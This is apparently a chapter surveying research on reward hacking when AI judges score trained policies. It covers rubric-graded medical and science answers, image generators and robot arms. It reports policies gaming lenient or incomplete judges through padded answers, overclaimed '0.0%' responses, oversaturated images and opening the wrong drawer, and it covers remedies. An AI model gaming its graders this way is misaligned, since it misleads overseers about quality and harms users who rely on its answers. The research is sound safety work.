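The evidence so far on rubrics is not encouraging. One of Liu and colleagues' small judges had a rubric for every request, and the reference judge still gave low scores to the policies trained with it. In principle, a rubric should leave a policy less room to mislead the judge, because it replaces an overall judgment of quality with a list of narrower questions. An invented ban on writing essays might lead gpt-oss-120b to give a refusal full marks, but the refusal should still fail a criterion such as "names three habits to change".

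### How a rubric becomes a reward

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Rubrics can also give negative weights to undesirable features, and an answer then earns credit for avoiding them, so the full formula is

(weight of good features present + weight of bad features avoided) / total weight

where the minus signs are ignored, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old who has had a fever since morning. The model replies, "This is probably a virus. Give her plenty to drink and some paracetamol, and check with your doctor before giving any medicine." Here is how two judges might score that reply on an invented rubric.

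| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends paracetamol and says to dose it by weight | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises checking with a doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward | | 6/14 = 0.43 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The lenient judge overlooked the missing dose, which a more careful judge would catch. But suppose the reply also claimed, falsely, that antibiotics would bring the fever down within an hour. No criterion covers that claim, so neither judge would deduct points for it until somebody changed the rubric.

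### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. Unlike Wang, Hao and colleagues, this team did not deliberately add biases to its judge.

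In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. All other settings were the same, including a small KL penalty. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were false positives.

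To track gaming during training, the team compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The *exploitation rate* is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects 78 points' worth, the rate is 39%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
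|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of the new credit was for things the policy had not done. Requiring a unanimous panel makes these estimates conservative. But the rate can also be noisy, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint. A criterion can lose credit by chance at one checkpoint and count as newly credited when it regains it later. As real progress slows, these chance returns make up more of the new credit, which could change the rate even if the policy had stopped learning new ways to exploit the judge.

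The scores are firmer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy before gaming became dominant. Because the policy finished better than it started, the run would not count as hacking under the stricter test in *Correlated Proxies*.

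HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. GPT-4.1, rather than a person, graded the answers against the physicians' criteria.

Training a larger policy did not reduce exploitation either. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both wrote better answers than the small model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

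To check the panel, medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or unmet, and the team scored each judge's agreement with them on a scale where 100 is perfect. The unanimous panel scored about 80 in both subjects and the weak judge about 75. The strong training judge also scored 80, so these scores are no reason to trust the panel over it. Some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved. The experts marked ordinary answers from older models, none of which had been trained against these judges.

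### Three ways to give too much credit

The team then used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the paracetamol without a dose. The judge had instructions to reject such answers. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. For example, it might accept "call the doctor if she gets worse" as a list of warning signs. In the remaining 29%, the match was too loose, as when an answer discusses dehydration in general but the criterion requires a specific sign of it.

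The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type of mistake made up almost the same share of the total for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes occur because checking rubrics is difficult, not because of weaknesses particular to one model. That is plausible, although a language model sorting mistakes into a fixed set of categories might produce similar proportions anyway.

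All three mistakes are forms of leniency, and they are much less bizarre than accepting "{" as the answer to a maths problem. They are also harder to spot, because a developer who read a few of these answers would find them on topic and mostly sensible.

### A warning that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. The team's cheaper alternative, the *self-internalisation gap*, uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

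gap = average of [log π(y | question) − log π(y | question and rubric)]

Here y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and the logs are averaged over its tokens. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This works because following a rubric is much easier than anticipating one. Even before training, the panel gave the model's answers to medical questions a score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. That is about twice the best score it reached without the rubric, after any amount of training with the weak judge. Answers written with the rubric are therefore a good target, and they remained so throughout training. The policy does not get closer to those answers by learning a trick that only fools the judge.

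In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the weak judge's score gave no signal to stop. But the benefit of stopping on time was small. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score was highest.

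### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge applied its rubrics fairly accurately, but according to the panel, the medical policy trained with it improved only when judged with the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the policy's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it.

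| Rating from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things the answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Training raised the share of disclaimer criteria met from 26% to 60%, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise, which suggests that the policy made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

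One RubricHub rubric, which Yang, Guo and colleagues print in full, shows how this can happen. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, an injury in which a ligament slips out of place. The rubric calls for a brief, direct answer, but it also requires two medical synonyms to appear at least twice each, a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. A policy can earn most of those points by burying a one-line answer in extra text.

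In these cases the judge follows its rubric, but the rubric is incomplete. Similarly, the workers rewarded copied summaries because their instructions did not mention copying. Even a perfect judge would apply the same incomplete rubric. The self-internalisation gap would not reveal the problem either, because it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric. It kept improving to the end of the run that produced these bloated answers.

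A stronger judge still helped somewhat. GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science, though, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The judges without rubrics were not neutral, however, because their prompt told them to count false claims, penalise padding, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. Those criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they also closely describe what the trained policy did wrong. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred.

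The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings did not see them. A better explanation may be that the answers to these questions grew by only about 70%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points, which lets an answer miss the one decision that matters and make up the loss with advice nobody requested. The reply about the feverish child could skip the warning signs and recover the five points through minor suggestions. In the paper, one trained model's response to an emergency first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters. Training on clinical consultations raised rubric scores, but the answers became less appropriate than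 the untrained model's when judged on physicians' criteria kept out of training. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet all of those in a group recovered a third of that loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length may be more a symptom than the cause.

### Dropping criteria at random

One proposed repair leaves the rubric unchanged but varies which criteria count during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, the training program ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. It uses the same selection for all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

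Suppose answer A beats answer C by five points on a single criterion, while answer B beats C by one point on each of five criteria. If a random half of the criteria is dropped at each training step, A's lead is five points half the time and zero the other half, while B's lead is usually two or three points. Dropout therefore makes the reward less reliable for an answer that depends on one trick, but also for an answer whose advantage is one vital piece of advice, such as calling an ambulance. Averaged over many steps, the relative size of the two leads does not change, so training still rewards a trick that fools the judge.

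The policies were Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters, and the training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the quality of answers to questions outside the training set. For the largest policy, dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peak score hardly changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with none dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

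The medical gains may be mostly noise. The largest gain, three points, came from the four-billion-parameter policy, the only one the team trained twice with the same dropout. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout. Nearly every other result comes from a single run. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance, but no person graded any of the answers.

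A variant drops similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a missing criterion cannot keep rewarding the same trick. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the paper's reported comparisons. The largest gain also came from the four-billion-parameter medical policy, where ordinary dropout had scored about a point higher in the earlier pair of runs.

### Attacking the rubric before training

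Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such omissions before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. Another, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the failure is real and serious. A third rewrites the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the change. The cycle runs up to seven times.

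In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for other factual errors. The repaired rubrics are hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Grading with rubrics written directly by a language model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a full bad answer, accuracy dropped to 71.7%.

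Policies trained with the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the margins varied. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate was 24.3%, against 22.8% with the best rival's rubrics and 15.6% before training. For the most capable policy, the figures were 42.4%, 42.2% and 40.0%.

These results show that attacking a rubric can improve it, but they are weaker evidence that policies then game it less. GPT-4.1 judged the trained policies and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training reward, so the two may share weaknesses. GPT-4.1 is also the judge that rewarded invented requirements in Liu and colleagues' experiment. *Rubric Armor* calls its evidence on reward hacking indirect. Language models confirmed all the defects, and no humans checked the repaired rubrics or the policies' answers.

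### How often does a generated rubric have a hole?

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on questions that cannot be answered honestly in the form requested. One task is to give a precise probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using only documents that report no prevention trials. The honest reply is that the documents do not support any number. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An attacking model that answered "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100, while the honest reply scored 36.

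Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if an attacker's unsupported answer scores at least as high as an honest one. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, and the attacker exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on the model. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that asked for decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploited on 64% of those harder tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models did no better. The researchers suspect that an attacker can use detailed criteria as directions.

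Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming reduced the exploit rate on the hard tasks from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the number of comparisons. Rubrics built from the researchers' own notes on what each document supports had no exploits in 45 tasks. However, the model that checked the attacker's answers used the same notes, so this result mainly shows that a good rubric is possible when its author already knows what the document supports.

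All these rates depend heavily on the checking model. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the researchers rated 40 answers without seeing the Claude checker's verdicts and agreed with it on 38. That supports the Claude checker, but one rater and 40 answers are not enough to establish which of the three is most accurate.

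Most of these tests used an attacker that had read the rubric and been told to exploit it. In a small experiment with no such attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, and the team kept the highest-scoring answer. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so there was no good answer to select. In the other 13, which each had at least one honest answer, an unsupported answer never scored highest. But choosing the best of five answers is much weaker optimisation than hundreds of training steps that each reinforce whatever the judge overrates.

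## Does it happen when the output is an image or a robot's movement?

Gaming might be harder when the output is an image or a movement, because anyone can see that a tennis racket is bent or that a robot has opened the wrong drawer, whereas checking a medical answer takes knowledge and time. The robot hand of 2017 fooled its evaluator only because the camera angle hid the gap between the hand and the object. But nobody can watch every picture or movement a policy produces during training, so developers use models to score images and video, and these models can miss faults that a person would notice at once.

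Some of these models learned from people's choices between pictures, so they reflect human tastes indirectly. Others only detect objects. In recent robot experiments, the rater is usually a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and estimates from a video whether the robot followed its instructions.

### Learning which pictures people prefer

Reward models for text-to-image models often learn from people's choices between two pictures generated from the same written prompt. Early ones, such as HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, adapt older networks that link pictures to captions. Newer ones, such as HPSv3, adapt larger vision-language models.

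In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often these models pick the picture that people preferred. HPSv2 was right on 83% of pairs from the dataset its developers released with it, but on 65–68% of pairs from three other datasets. Across all four, HPSv3 averaged 75% and HPSv2 70%.

People disagree about pictures, so no model could score 100%. Liu and colleagues allow for this with the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry, which adds random noise to both scores before comparing them:

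P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the noise. If σ is 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 92% chance that people prefer A. The team's own reward model adds random noise to pictures in the compressed form that image generators work with, then scores them. Adding more noise leaves less of the picture to judge, so σ grows. At the noise level the team normally uses for scoring, the same lead gives only a 60% chance.

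The team trained an image generator on this reward model for 150 steps. PickScore, which was not used in training, rose along with the reward. That is encouraging, but PickScore was also trained on people's choices of pictures and may share the reward model's biases. Longer training led to overoptimisation, with unrequested objects and a drift in style. Liu and colleagues suspect that scoring compressed pictures can miss fine defects, which training then amplifies.

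### Pictures that score well and look wrong

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reward by training the same image generator, Janus-Pro, on each. HPS, the human preference model, was the only one of the three that imitates people's preferences. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave points when the picture contained the objects in the prompt. The third, ORM, was a vision-language model that its developers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

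Each generator improved at what its own reward measured and usually got worse at something else. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes centered on one or two objects, which scored lower for beauty. With every reward, the generators drew misshapen things, such as bent tennis rackets, people with duplicate limbs, and a human body merged with the head of a bear.

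The team assembled 202 pairs of pictures to test whether reward models detect such faults. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one was distorted, according to human labels.

| Reward model | Scored the undistorted picture higher | Tie | Scored the distorted picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
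| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS scored the undistorted picture higher in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector usually gave both pictures the same score, because it still identified a bent racket as a racket. Its scores differed in 59 pairs, and the undistorted picture scored higher in 46 of them.

These results suggest that HPS and the detector mostly ignore distortion rather than reward it. Training doesn't directly encourage or discourage a fault that leaves the score unchanged, so the fault can spread as a side effect of changes that do raise the score, such as stronger colours or more recognisable objects. The oversaturated colours are a clear case of gaming, but some of the misshapen objects may be side effects. Aesthetic Score, which rates beauty, is more worrying because it gave the distorted picture the higher score in 58%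 of pairs, but these counts don't show how large the gaps between scores were.

Training on HPS and the object detector together gave more balanced results, but the pictures still looked oversaturated and unrealistic. Neither reward penalizes bent rackets, so the combined reward does not penalize them either.

Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward that measures distortion directly. They ask a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability it gives to "no" as the score. The question began as one line. A program then repeatedly reviewed the model's mistakes on about 200 example pictures and rewrote the question to reduce them. The final wording mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward scored the undistorted picture higher in 161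 of the 202 pairs, or 80%. Hong and colleagues do not say in the main text whether those pairs were separate from the pictures used to tune the question.

The team then added the detector's score to the training reward. GPT-4o rated the resulting pictures from 0 to 1 on the WISE benchmark. The overall score is weighted 70% on matching the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on beauty.

| Training reward | Realism, 1-billion model | Overall, 1-billion model | Realism, 7-billion model | Overall, 7-billion model |
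|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| HPS and artefact detector | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

According to GPT-4o, training on HPS alone made the smaller generator better on every measure. It made the larger one's pictures more beautiful (0.65 against 0.55) but less realistic and worse overall. The smaller model's pictures were poor to begin with, so it may have had more room to improve. The artefact detector raised realism more than the object detector did, but the object detector improved the larger model's overall score more.

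No human panel rated the final pictures, and the artefact detector is itself an AI judge. The detector preferred the distorted picture in 39 of the pairs, so longer training might produce distortions that it accepts.

### Scores or comparisons?

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a widely used image generator, with GRPO and eight pictures per prompt. When HPSv2, a human preference model, supplied the reward, its scores kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures suddenly became extremely oversaturated. When UnifiedReward, a vision-language model, supplied the reward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

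Scores from other reward models would not have revealed the problem with HPSv2. The team scored the trained generator with PickScore, ImageReward and a model that rates beauty, none of which was used in training. All three rated its pictures slightly higher than the original generator's, even though the trained generator's pictures tended to be oversaturated. PickScore and ImageReward may share HPSv2's bias towards strong colour. The trained generator's score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether a picture contains the details specified in the prompt. On 400 sample checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

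Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO scales scores. Pictures drawn from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores, and GRPO divides them by their spread, which magnifies tiny differences. Four pictures that score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 have the same effect on training as four that score 0, 1, 2 and 3. If those small differences reflect a preference for strong colour, training pushes the model towards strong colour as hard as it would if the differences were large.

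Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons by a different vision-language model. The model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Pictures from this training did not become oversaturated or dark, and the UniGenBench score reached 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores. Computing the rewards took seven seconds per step instead of three. Reversing a random 10% of the comparison results lowered the score only to 67.9.

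The explanation is incomplete, however, because GRPO also divides the win rates by their spread, so the updates are no smaller on average. Win rates remove the bonus for winning by a wide margin. Suppose one picture in a group of eight scores far above the other seven, which are nearly equal. With raw scores, GRPO gives the top picture a value of about 2.6 after scaling. With win rates that rank the pictures clearly, it gets only about 1.5. A garish picture that the reward model wildly overrates therefore has less influence on training.

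The team also tested the two changes separately by turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. This made training more stable and greatly reduced the darkening, even without a new judge. But it added only 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came from switching the judge to the model that compares pictures directly.

### The wrong drawer

None of these image experiments had an exact measure of true quality, so the researchers judged the pictures by eye and with other models. A robot in a simulator is easier to check because the simulator records where every object ended up. Luo and colleagues used such records to study a robot arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.

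The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as opening the wrong drawer if the upper drawer moved more than 20 millimetres further out. Before reinforcement learning, a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

The training reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model built to judge robots. It estimated the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run included 5,040 attempts. They tested the trained policies on 512 fixed starting conditions and later ran some of the policies on a physical arm without further training.

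| Training reward | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the physical arm | Wrong drawer on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In all five runs with Robometer, both successes and wrong-drawer failures increased. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures nearly tripled. Each of the three policies trained with Robometer made this mistake more often than any of the three trained on the simulator's measurement. Over 120 trials per reward, the wrong-drawer failure rates differed by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

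Rewards other than Robometer's final score had the same flaw. Training on another robot judge, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Robometer's developers recommend a recipe that also rewards progress along the way and ends an attempt once Robometer's confidence in success is high. Training with that recipe raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. In a related set of drawer attempts, the recipe's test for success accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

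In a second set of runs, most of the new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. Luo and colleagues started with a policy already trained on learned rewards and compared each attempt before and after further training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had originally failed in other ways, 189 became wrong-drawer failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 attempts went from success to wrong-drawer failure, while 50 went from wrong-drawer failure to success.

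Whether the robot got better overall depends on how much harm a mistake does, as with convincing errors in text. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as a success does good, the 10.9-point increase in failures slightly outweighs the 10.2-point increase in successes.

### Why both usual checks passed

In this case, the reward model could tell success from failure, and the policy succeeded more often after training. A developer would normally check for both.

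The standard measure for the first question is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored 0.850. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, and most of the others were attempts in which the robot made little progress. The overall figure is a weighted average of how well Robometer separates successes from each kind of failure:

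0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

Robometer separated successes from ordinary failures very well (0.914), but it barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures (0.539). Ordinary failures made up 83% of the total, which hid this weakness.

The success rate passed for a related reason. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Because both outcomes scored above that average, training should make both more common, as it did with correct answers and convincing errors in the earlier worked example.

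The team tested what Robometer was responding to by keeping the videos the same and changing the instruction. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer did recognise the general task. When it was "open the top drawer", the same attempts should also have scored badly, but they averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for attempts that had opened the top drawer. Robometer had learned to recognise a drawer being opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

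The 2017 robot hand hid its mistake from the camera, but here the camera showed the mistake plainly, so a better view would not have helped. People are usually better at spotting such mistakes, but no person was rating these attempts.

### One flaw with opposite results

If the rule about competing outcomes explains the wrong-drawer failures, it should also predict where such failures will not grow. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or a similar red.

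The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position instead of its colour. With the near-red decoy, Robometer also scored a stack higher if the cube had come from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. If the policy shifted towards the second position, it would stack whichever cube was there. The team wrote down a prediction for three arrangements before training the policies.

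| Position of the target | Decoy | Predicted effect on wrong-cube stacks | Wrong-cube stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. The first two arrangements differ only in which cube stands where, but training with Robometer ruined the policy in the first. It raised success to between 84% and 88% in the second and third. When the team trained on the simulator's record of successful target stacks instead of Robometer's judgments, wrong-cube stacks disappeared in the first arrangement too.

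The third arrangement gave the most surprising result, because half of its attempts used the near-red decoy in the position that had caused the failure. With the blue decoy, Robometer's ratings depended more on which cube the robot had stacked, and they favoured the target. The policy chose much the same position whichever decoy was present, so the stronger preference from the blue-decoy attempts also led it to the target in the near-red ones. Sensible users could not protect gullible ones in this way in Williams and colleagues' simulations, because the chatbot could tell them apart.

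Developers can use the same reasoning to check a proposed reward before training. They collect a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, label the wrong-object failures, and score every attempt with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The comparison is with all attempts for the drawers, but only with successful stacks for the cubes, because picking up the decoy replaces picking up the target. On a physical robot, a person can label these few hundred attempts from video, which is much less work than labelling all 5,040 attempts in a training run.

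The check was correct in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. However, those studies cover only two tasks, and several share the same starting policy. The check also requires the developer to name the failure in advance, so it would miss a mistake that nobody thought to label.

A flawed reward did not always lead to gaming. In another set of experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which produced a different robot movement. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings. They increased in all five drawer settings that used Robometer, but in none of the six that used LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction.

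When failures did increase, the results could be worse than in the main experiment. In one of those drawer runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A few wrong-drawer patterns had the highest scores, and strong optimisation concentrated on them.

### Removing the evidence that the judge misreads

In the runs that began with the previously trained policy, stopping early would have reduced wrong-drawer failures but not prevented them, and it would have given up most of the gain in successes. Wrong-drawer failures were up 0.7 points after a quarter of training and kept rising, to 3.8 points above the starting level by the end. Over the same period, successes rose from 1.1 to 8.4 points above the starting level.

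Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames that Robometer scores, leaving Robometer and the instruction the same. After each attempt, their program copies the simulator's record and puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. It then redraws the eight frames for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed, so they contain no achievement to reward.

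On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-drawer failures, and this held in training. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own measurement. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. In the cube arrangement that had gone badly, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

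Two further tests support the explanation. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. The other test used a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. On the drawers, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer by more than that, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them. After training on this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

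The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back and a reliable way to tell which objects the instruction mentions. It also means Robometer can no longer detect what the robot does to the other objects, so a policy could knock them over without losing reward. This caused no extra trouble here, as the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer, including successful attempts, rose by 4.7 points, compared with 5.0 points for training on the simulator's measurement.

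As another remedy, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 attempts that the simulator had marked as successes or failures, then used its estimate as the reward for the previously trained policy. Success rose by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's estimate by Robometer's score did no better than the classifier alone. A few hundred correct labels for one task therefore worked better than a general judge, although the labels would be harder to obtain without a simulator.

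### False success in other robot tasks

AI judges of robots also err by declaring success too early. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. It often marked the task as complete while the robot was still picking up the nut. They then trained a policy on these verdicts alone. The reward rose during training but, unlike with the drawer policy, real success did not. The robot never completed the task in any of five runs.

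Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the judge receives. A person first demonstrates the task a few times, typically three to ten, and marks when it is complete. A program cuts each demonstration off at every moment, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a clearer instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

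share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

and repeats this for 100 steps.

Because of the small weight in the formula, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. An instruction that leads the judge to reject everything scores 1.00, while one that rejects 98% of unfinished clips and accepts every finished one scores 0.99. The search can therefore get stuck on a judge that never gives a reward. To avoid this, Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result. They report that policies trained with the rewritten instructions outperformed those trained with other vision-language judges that had few or no examples. They also used the method to train a physical robot arm to put a lid on a pot. A visual judge can be useful when a developer first corrects its most damaging mistakes.

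However, the clips all come from an expert's attempts, so none show a robot that has finished the wrong action, only one that has not yet finished the right one. An instruction that stops a judge from declaring success too early might still let it accept the wrong drawer, because the search would contain no example of that mistake. Luo and colleagues recommend training robot judges on videos of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

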